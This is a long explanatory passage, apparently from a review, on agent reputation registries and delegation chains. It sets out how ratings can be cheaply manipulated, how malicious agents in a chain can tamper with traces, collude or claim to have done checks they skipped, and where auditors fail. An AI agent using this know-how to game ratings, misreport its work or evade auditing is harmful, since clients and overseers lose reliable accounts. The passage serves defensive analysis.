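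One condition is that all the numbers measure the same thing on the same scale. Reviewers enter ratings out of 5 or 100, yes-or-no answers and even revenue in dollars. An agent with one rating of 90 and one "yes", recorded as 1, has an average of 45.5. Clients can filter records by label, but reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for both five-point and 100-point ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list that assigns each label a unit and a permitted range.

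The score should also withstand a few dishonest reviewers. If an agent has n records with an average of m, an attacker can change the average to any target τ by adding one record with the value

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9. One more record of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero, and the registry accepts values as low as −10³⁸. Quicknode's explorer ignores values outside 0 to 100, so this attack would not affect its scores.

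With that limit in place, an attacker can still post several ratings of 100. To raise the average from m to τ, the number required is

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more, all of 100, to reach 90. Among records that appear to use a 100-point scale, one top rating was enough to bring the median agent on each chain to 90, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Damaging the most-rated agent would take more effort, but 171 ratings of zero would bring it below 90 for about 46 cents at Base's median fee.

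Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, so that one extreme value has little effect. This would help agents with many honest ratings. But the average rated agent on Base has only about four records, so five false ones would outnumber them and skew even the median.

Each record should also reflect a real interaction, but the registry doesn't check this. Finally, manipulating a score should cost more than an attacker can gain from it. Among the Base agents to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee for one record. This shows that manipulation is cheap but doesn't establish that it is profitable, because an agent's past income is a poor measure of what it would earn from a better score. Xiong and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

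The standard's designers expected others to build reputation systems that decide which reviewers to trust, and they never recommended the unfiltered average. Xiong and colleagues found that these systems do not exist yet.

### Ratings from strangers and staged sales

A rating may come from someone who never dealt with the agent, or from a real transaction that the agent's owner staged to get the rating. A remedy for one problem may do little about the other.

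To stop strangers from rating agents, Xiong and colleagues recommend that every record refer to an interaction that anyone can verify, such as a payment. The registry would have to confirm that the money reached the rated agent before the reviewer posted the rating. This would be difficult at present because 668 of the 669 records on Base that cited an x402 payment cited one to the same escrow account. The escrow holds clients' money until a job is finished, then pays the agent at a different address from the one in the ERC-8004 registry, so a strict check would reject nearly all of these records.

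Proof of payment doesn't stop staged sales. Suppose an agent's owner uses a second wallet to buy a $5 report from the agent. The owner gets a genuine proof of payment, posts a rating of 100 from that wallet, and later has the agent send the $5 back by another route. The owner loses only the transaction fees. A receipt signed by the service, as in Sello, wouldn't help either, because the owner also controls the service.

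It is hard to tell how common staged sales are. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 records with a payment proof, or 92.6%, the same share as among records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof gives clients no useful information, since reviewers can write whatever they like in that field. However, 669 of the 770 records point to real payments, including at least 612 from flagged reviewers. Sybils may have staged these payments or copied the references from other people's transactions. But if the marketplace behind the escrow funded its customers' wallets, some flagged reviewers may be real customers.

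Two of the recommendations are more relevant to staged sales. The first is to make influence expensive, either by requiring reviewers to put up a stake that they lose after a successful dispute or by giving larger payments more weight. A stake may not deter much here, because a staged sale has no cheated customer to start a dispute. If larger payments get more weight, the owner has to send itself $1,000 instead of $5, but it still gets the money back. If a marketplace took 5% of every sale, as Jurca and Faltings's idea of transaction charges would allow, staging the $1,000 sale would cost $50.

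The second recommendation is to treat all wallets with the same original funder as one reviewer, and to extend the ban on rating one's own agent to wallets that share the owner's funder. This would catch a careless owner, but a careful one could fund a second wallet through an exchange, and honest customers of that exchange might then be counted as one reviewer.

### The validation registry

Independent validation could provide better evidence than ratings, but it has progressed slowly. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry as running only on test networks while a working group settled how to handle certificates from enclaves. When 0G Labs (2026) brought ERC-8004 to its blockchain in June, it deployed only the identity and reputation registries, and in July it still described the standard as a draft. Xiong and colleagues also list the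 validation registry's deployment as pending in a version of their paper that dates from late September or later, judging by the AI models credited for editing it. Developers have proposed an extension, *ERC-8294*, for networks of several validators.

There are no comparable figures for how much the use of ERC-8004 has grown since May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, but this total isn't limited to ERC-8004.

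Even if the validation registry becomes available, clients will need to know who the validators are. In Ethereum's later draft, the agent's owner or operator requests the check, chooses the validator and supplies the data. They could therefore choose an accomplice or leave out inconvenient data. A validator that checks claims by repeating the work can also verify a calculation more easily than whether a customer received $120, which rerunning the work can't establish.

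### Comparing usage reports from both sides

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a marketplace that accepts reports only from agents that have used each other's services. Every hour or day, the calling agent submits a signed summary with the number of calls it made, how many succeeded, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. The agent that received the calls can publish its own count. If the caller reports 1,000 calls and the other agent counted 200, the marketplace can investigate.

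An algorithm called AgentRank-UC then ranks the agents by how much others use them and how well they perform. It adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links. The usage part divides each caller's influence among the agents it calls. A caller that makes 90 calls to one agent and 10 to another passes 90% of its influence to the first and 10% to the second, so making more calls doesn't increase its total influence.

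The marketplace also audits a random 1% to 5% of the relationships between agents each period. If an audit always exposed a lie, an agent that lied about one relationship for 50 periods would have a 92% chance of being caught at a 5% audit rate and about a 40% chance at 1%. The marketplace penalizes agents it catches by reducing their influence in the ranking or excluding them from it. An agent could return under a new name, but new identities start with limited influence that grows over time.

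These checks work less well against what Krishanamachari and Rajesh call usage pumping, in which colluding agents call each other to appear popular. If two agents really make 1,000 pointless calls, their counts agree and an audit of the call records finds nothing missing. The marketplace has to look for suspicious patterns instead, such as a sudden increase in calls within a small group, but a patient group could add calls gradually. Comparing counts also can't reveal a caller that exaggerates the quality of the results, because the other agent reports only the number of calls.

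### Limiting what buyers can lose

AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested audit rules), limits how much money buyers can put at risk instead of trying to work out which ratings are honest. Agents extend trust to each other in fixed amounts, and a buyer can pay a seller only if chains of trust between them have enough capacity for the payment. The payment ties up that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback releases it, while negative feedback removes it permanently.

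Suppose honest agents have only two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of $10. Together they can have at most $20 at risk with that group. The attacker can create 10,000 fake identities (Sybils), stage sales between them and let them trust each other with $1,000 each, but every payment from an honest buyer must cross one of the two links. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, the amount at risk stayed within the limit, as the rule guarantees.

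An attacker can raise the limit by serving honest buyers well, because their positive feedback extends more trust to it. If the attacker then cheats those buyers, they can lose only as much as they trusted it with. But a shop that never learns its agent skipped the fraud check will give positive feedback, which makes the capacity available for the next payment.

A malicious buyer could instead make false complaints to use up the trust between honest agents. To make this attack cost money, AgentValve gives a buyer access to honest agents' trust only after the buyer has paid an honest seller and given positive feedback. If chains can have at most H links, each dollar paid can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents, or $3 when the maximum is four links.

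Approving a typical payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum. This is negligible for a $120 refund but substantial for an agent that has received $0.70 in total, like the median paid agent on Base. Someone also has to choose the honest agents from which the first links of trust start, so the system isn't completely open.

### When discarding a reputation pays

A bad rating or a loss of trust matters to an owner only if it wants to keep the identity. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat its current customers, abandon its reputation and start again. In simplified form, let X be what the agent can take from the business it currently handles, and K the direct cost of starting again. Let W be the value of its future business if it keeps its reputation, and W₀ the value if it starts again. Cheating pays when

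X > (W − W₀) + K

Suppose an established agent earns $100 a month, while a new one would earn nothing for three months and then earn the same. If starting again costs $5 and we ignore discounting, cheating is profitable when the agent can take more than $305.

A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also attracts more business and so increases X. An excellent score therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay honest when it receives an unusually large order. Gatta and colleagues also distinguish the score from the length of the agent's record, because customers are likely to entrust more to an agent with a long history than to a newcomer with the same score.

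If clients on ERC-8004 look only at the average rating, a single false rating can give a new agent an excellent score at once, rather than after three months. W − W₀ is then close to zero, so even a small theft is profitable. Clients that require a long record make starting again slower, but an owner can lengthen the record with staged sales. An owner could also buy a well-rated identity and use it to cheat.

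A stake that the agent loses if it cheats raises the threshold. With a $500 stake, the agent in the example would need to take more than $805. But a stake also ties up honest agents' money, and Gatta and colleagues find that it can affect how much effort those agents put into their work. Escrow reduces X instead. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, the client's payment stays in escrow until an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. This protects the client as long as the evaluator can tell whether the agent did the work.

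Another proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, links an agent's identities on different blockchains to one main account. Penalties stay with that account even if the agent drops one identity and links a new one. This makes it harder to escape a penalty by moving to another chain, but an owner who can open a new, unlinked main account can still leave old penalties behind.

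## Checking the previous agent in a chain of delegation

A rating on a public ledger describes an agent that the client dealt with directly. If that agent passes part of the job to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third, the client may never learn which agent did what. Each agent deals only with the one before it and the one after it, so a false claim in the middle of the chain reaches the client as part of the finished result.

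*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of this kind. Each agent decides which part of the task it can do, does it, and sends the result and the remaining work to another agent it chooses. The last agent returns the answer to the user. Nobody plans the route in advance or sees all of it during the work.

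### What the third and fourth agents can detect

In the protocol that Laws and colleagues propose, each agent writes a message stating what it did, what remains to be done, and who is to do it next. The agent includes a hash of the previous message, signs its own message, and adds it to the earlier ones. It then passes on the whole collection, called the trace.

The recipient can check either its immediate predecessor's signature (sender verification) or every signature and hash in the trace (full-trace verification). In both cases, it also checks the user's signature on the original request.

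Suppose the shop gives a complaint to a chain of four agents. A looks up the order and reports that the customer paid $120. B does the fraud check, C pays the refund, and D writes to the customer and reports to the shop. Before passing the trace to C, B changes the amount in A's entry to $1,200. A's signature no longer matches the entry, and B can't replace it without A's key.

Under sender verification, C checks B's signature on B's own message. The signature is valid, so C pays $1,200. D checks C's signature, which is also valid, and reports success. Laws and colleagues write that sender verification detects tampering by the immediate predecessor, but the check they define covers only the message the predecessor signed, not the older entries that agent passed along.

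Under full-trace verification, C compares A's signature with the altered entry, finds that they don't match, and refuses the task before paying, so D receives nothing. If C had skipped the check, D would have found the same mismatch, but only after the payment.

C's refusal doesn't prove that B is guilty, because C could have altered the entry and then accused B. An outside auditor therefore blames both, much as CONFESS fines both parties to a disagreement. Laws and colleagues expect a reputation system to identify the dishonest agent over time, since that agent would keep appearing in disputes with different partners. This takes longer if B and C mostly work with each other.

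Sender verification can leave even more suspects. If an audit finds the mismatch after D has finished, B, C or D could have altered the entry. The audit can identify B as the culprit only if B's signed message contains a hash of the altered entry.

B could also delete A's entry and attach its own message directly to the shop's request. The remaining signatures and hashes would be valid, but the request would still name A as its recipient. The auditor checks that each named recipient signed the next message. Laws and colleagues don't list this check for receiving agents, so C might accept the shortened trace even under full-trace verification.

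If an agent signs two different messages for the same step and the auditor obtains both, the messages prove that agent's guilt without implicating anyone else. If a task never comes back, the auditor collects the traces the agents hold and blames both the last known sender and its intended recipient.

### Valid signatures on false statements

B can deceive the shop without altering anything. It can skip the fraud check and write in its own message that the check found nothing suspicious. Every signature and hash is then still valid. As with receipts, the signatures show who made the claim, but not whether it is true.

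Collusion defeats the check on the amount as well. If A is willing to help B, A can sign an entry for $1,200, and neither C nor D will find a mismatch. An operator that runs both A and B can do this alone. Laws and colleagues allow for several malicious agents in one system but assume that they don't collude.

The rule for assigning blame also depends on this assumption. Suppose B alters A's entry and its accomplice C accepts the altered entry. D then finds the mismatch and refuses the task. The auditor blames C and D because the check failed on the link between them, so B escapes suspicion and D falls under it even if D is honest.

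### The harm from one malicious agent

Laws and colleagues tested their attacks on AgentNet, an existing system for such chains, using teams of four agents, one of them malicious. The tasks came from HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the facts needed for each answer among the agents so that none can solve a task alone. The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol or on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and each team attempted 20 tasks five times under each attack. Without an attacker, the GPT-6.1 Sol team solved the tasks 91% of the time and the Qwen team 38%.

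The 13 attacks fall into three classes by aim. The table gives the range of effects within each class, except that the last row covers only the two attacks aimed at agents' records of past tasks.

| Aim and measure of harm | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers: share of otherwise solved tasks that failed | 43–100% | 56–100% |
| Higher cost: input tokens compared with normal | 3.5–7.7 times | 1.5–4.1 times |
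| Higher cost: time compared with normal | 1.3–2.7 times | 1.4–3.2 times |
| Stolen information: share of relevant past tasks leaked | 93–94% | 55% |

These figures cover only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that happened in 63% to 74% of runs, depending on the attack. An attack that always succeeded in those runs therefore spoiled about 70% of the tasks the team would otherwise have solved.

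The protocol adds little overhead by comparison. Laws and colleagues found that the added cryptography took milliseconds, while an average task took the GPT-6.1 Sol team about 45 seconds. They therefore recommend full-trace verification as the default. The number of signature checks grows with the square of the chain's length, because each agent rechecks everything before it. Four agents make 10 checks in total and a hundred make 5,050, but at an assumed 0.1 milliseconds per check, even 5,050 checks would take only about half a second.

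### What the auditor's 98% measures

The auditor first checks the signatures and hashes. If they are valid, GPT-6.1 Sol reads a summary of each step and flags one agent as malicious. Laws and colleagues report that their auditor detects and correctly attributes attacks 98% of the time, averaged over the 13 attacks.

Four of the attacks changed the user's request or earlier entries, so full-trace verification catches them while the task is still running. It implicates two agents each time, and these cases are counted as successes in the 98% figure because one of the two is responsible. Precision, which gives only half credit for such a pair, averages 83%. In the other nine attacks, the model named the right agent 97% of the time on average. Its lowest accuracy was 83%, for an agent that passed on false intermediate results. Random guessing among four agents would be right 25% of the time.

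Calling this a detection rate would be misleading, though, because the auditor's instructions state that exactly one agent is an adversary and tell it to name one even if none stands out. Laws and colleagues report no test on traces without an attacker, where an auditor that followed these instructions would accuse an innocent agent every time. They intend the auditor for cases where a user already suspects something. But honest teams also give wrong answers, in 9% of tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol and 62% with Qwen, and a user who requested an audit after each wrong answer would get repeated false accusations.

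The result also depends on telling the auditor what to look for. On seven of the attacks, the auditor found the culprit 64% of the time with instructions adapted from an earlier benchmark, which ask who made the mistake behind a wrong answer. Describing an attacker's possible aims in the instructions raised this to 96%. The rate rose most, from 14% to 100%, when an agent stole another's records without making the answer wrong. The traces came from attacks on the undefended system, so none of the attackers was trying to mislead the auditor.

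### One unverifiable step in the middle

A stronger check would establish whether B produced its fraud report with the model it claims to use. Someone could give that model the same input again and compare the two outputs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes this as a substitute for running the model in an enclave. The check works only if the model gives nearly the same output each time, and models differ widely in how consistent they are. In Zhou's comparison of nine models, where 1 means identical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169.

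Under Zhou's chain verifiability theorem, one agent that can't be checked in this way leaves a gap in the verification of the whole chain. Suppose reruns are possible for A, C and D but not for B. A rerun of C can show that C correctly processed the message it received from B, but not that B's declared model wrote that message. A rerun of D has the same problem, because D's input depends on C's. Even though C and D each pass their own test, nobody can trace the final result back to the shop's request through verified steps.

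The position of an unverifiable agent in the chain therefore matters. If D were the only agent that nobody could rerun, the steps up to C would remain verifiable. Zhou recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and keeping the others at the end. If an unverifiable agent has to be in the middle, a checkpoint after it can restore confidence in the later steps. The checkpoint could be a human review, an enclave or a second execution of the same step. Without one, the record should mark the later results as only partly verifiable.

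Hirvonen and Ranjbaran's impossibility result about relayed information concerns agents that gain by distorting it, whereas Zhou's theorem applies whatever B's motives are. Zhou's theorem is about how an output was produced, not whether the output is correct. The shop can still look up the order and see that the customer paid $120, however B arrived at its message. The missing link matters more for the fraud check, because there is no separate record of the right answer.

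Reruns also give only statistical assurance. If a model passes 50 independent checks, Zhou calculates with 99% confidence that it would fail on at most about 9% of similar requests. With 200 checks, the limit is 2.3%. Passing is harder to define for prose, because the same model may phrase an answer differently each time. Zhou requires prose to score at least 0.10 for similarity, but outputs from different providers' models averaged 0.114, so a substitute model could often pass. Zhou combines this score with three other measures of similarity.

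### Why both parties should sign a delegation

After an incident, the shop also needs to know which agent delegated work to which. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) considers agents run by different companies, each with its own signing key. Suppose agent C's record names agent B as the one that gave it the job, and only C has signed the record. Anyone who steals C's key can produce such a record, because a valid link needs only a hash of B's record, which is public. The thief can make B's operator appear responsible for work that B never requested.

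Liu and Yu require B's signature as well. B and C both sign a statement that contains a hash of B's record and the details of C's, including a hash of C's output. A thief who has only C's key can't complete the statement. The statement also protects C, which can prove that B hired it. An attacker with both keys can still invent a delegation, and so can B and C if they collude.

The protocol of Laws and colleagues gives some of the same protection, since the sender signs a message that names the recipient and the recipient then signs the next message. But the sender never signs anything that covers the recipient's output. In Liu and Yu's design, B has to be online to sign after C produces its result, and the delegation fails if B doesn't respond. This gives B some power over C, because B can refuse to sign if it sees that the result is bad, leaving C without proof that B ordered the work.

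One test ran a tool, two agents and a language model on a single computer. All 30 tasks signed by both parties passed verification, and the verifier rejected a staged claim signed only by the hired agent. Tasks signed by both parties took 813.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 770.8 for tasks without signed evidence. Much of that difference is probably random variation, because tasks signed only by the hired agent took even longer, at 826.2 milliseconds. Creating and checking the evidence took about 28 milliseconds. The test didn't include delays on the public internet or waiting for another company to respond.

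### How errors add up along a chain

None of these signatures catches an honest mistake. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the example of a contract review that passes through three agents. Each returns a confident, plausible result and reports no problem, yet the final answer may well be wrong.

If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the chain's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its steps. Five steps that are each right 90% of the time give

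0.9⁵ = 0.59

so the final result is right 59% of the time. Now suppose someone checks each step. If r is the chance that a step is right and v is the share of its errors that the check catches, the step's reliability rises to

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)

With r = 0.9 and v = 0.5, r′ is 0.95. Five such steps give 0.95⁵ = 0.77, or 77%.

This formula counts every caught error as a success, which assumes that the agent corrects it. If the task stops instead, the chain still delivers a correct result only 59% of the time. It stops in 23% of cases and delivers a wrong result in the remaining 18%. The check still prevents more than half of the wrong deliveries, but it leaves the owner with more unfinished work.

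Checking the whole trace can catch more errors than checking only the previous step. Suppose a chain has five steps, and each recipient re-examines all the earlier work and independently catches half of the errors that remain. Five recipients then check the first step, but only one checks the last. If agents can still correct the errors they find, reliability rises to about 91%. This takes 15 checks instead of five, and checking the work itself takes far more effort than checking a signature.

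Correlation between the steps' errors can raise or lower these figures. If all five steps tend to fail on the same difficult tasks, fewer tasks are affected and the chain succeeds more often. Five unchecked steps that always fail together succeed 90% of the time instead of 59%. If no two steps ever fail on the same task, the rate falls to 50%. Mittal gives a lower limit on the success rate that holds for any correlation, because the chance that the chain fails is at most the sum of the steps' individual chances of failing. With checks that catch half the errors, that sum is 5 × 5% = 25%, so the chain succeeds at least 75% of the time.

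But that limit assumes a fixed catch rate, and the catch rate falls when a worker's and its checker's errors are correlated. As Mittal points out, agents with the same training data and prompts tend to make the same mistakes. If a checker built on the worker's model catches only 10% of its errors, each step's reliability is 91% and the chain's is 62%, barely better than with no checks. Correlation also weakens repeated checks. If every later agent overlooks what the first checker overlooked, the ten extra checks in the previous example catch no further errors, and reliability falls from 91% back to 77%.

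### Making each agent answer for the one it hired

The owner may not be able to obtain the whole trace. If A hires B and B hires C, B may not want A to know who C is, and A has no contract that gives it access to C's records. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests transitive accountability for such cases. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report that might state whether C finished, how good the result was and what resources it used. A monitors B's ability to monitor C rather than C itself, and a trusted third party could certify that ability. In a longer chain, each agent would likewise verify and answer for the agent it hired.

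This limits A's costs, because A has only one supplier to check however long the chain becomes. An audit of the whole trace has to cover every step. That is quick for short chains, where Laws and colleagues' auditor took an average of 3.3 seconds when it used the language model, but it becomes a burden when checking a step means repeating hours of work. But certifying B's monitoring also costs money, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and verification can cost more than a small task is worth.

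The recursive approach also protects privacy better. A full trace shows each agent everything earlier agents wrote, and an auditor sees all of it. B's report can leave out C's name, C's methods and any customer data C handled. Tomašev and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which require more computation.

The drawback is that A has only B's word for what C did. Because B is answerable for C, it has a reason to check C's work, but also a reason to hide any failure it finds. Suppose it would cost B $10 to redo a job that C did badly, and A would charge B $20 if it discovered that B had concealed the failure. B gains by concealing it if A has less than a 50% chance of finding out. A is likely to find out about a refund of the wrong amount, but not about a skipped fraud check. With a full trace, A would at least have C's own signed statement, which B can't rewrite.

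B may also be a poor judge of C's work. Agents often delegate because they lack a skill, and an agent that can't translate a contract can't easily tell whether the translation is accurate. Tomašev and colleagues would allow a delegation only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If a task is too subjective or resource-intensive to verify, the agent should divide it into smaller parts until each part can be checked, for example by automated tests. This suits programming better than translation, because a translated document may use terms inconsistently even if every sentence passes its check.

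The recursive approach makes liability simpler because A doesn't need to find out who was at fault. If a refund goes wrong, A claims from B, and B has to recover the money from C. A trace can leave the auditor with two suspects, and even when it clearly identifies C, A may have no contract with C under which to claim. But under the recursive approach, A can recover only what B can pay. If C causes a loss of $1,000 and B has a deposit of $50, A recovers $50. An operator could place an agent with little money in the middle of a chain to absorb such claims.

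Agents could combine the two approaches by keeping the full trace sealed unless there is a dispute. Liu and Yu's records already contain a hash of each output instead of the output, so they reveal little about the work. A could rely on B's reports in ordinary cases and ask an auditor to open the records after a loss. The auditor could then compare C's output with the signed hash, if B or C had kept a copy of the output.
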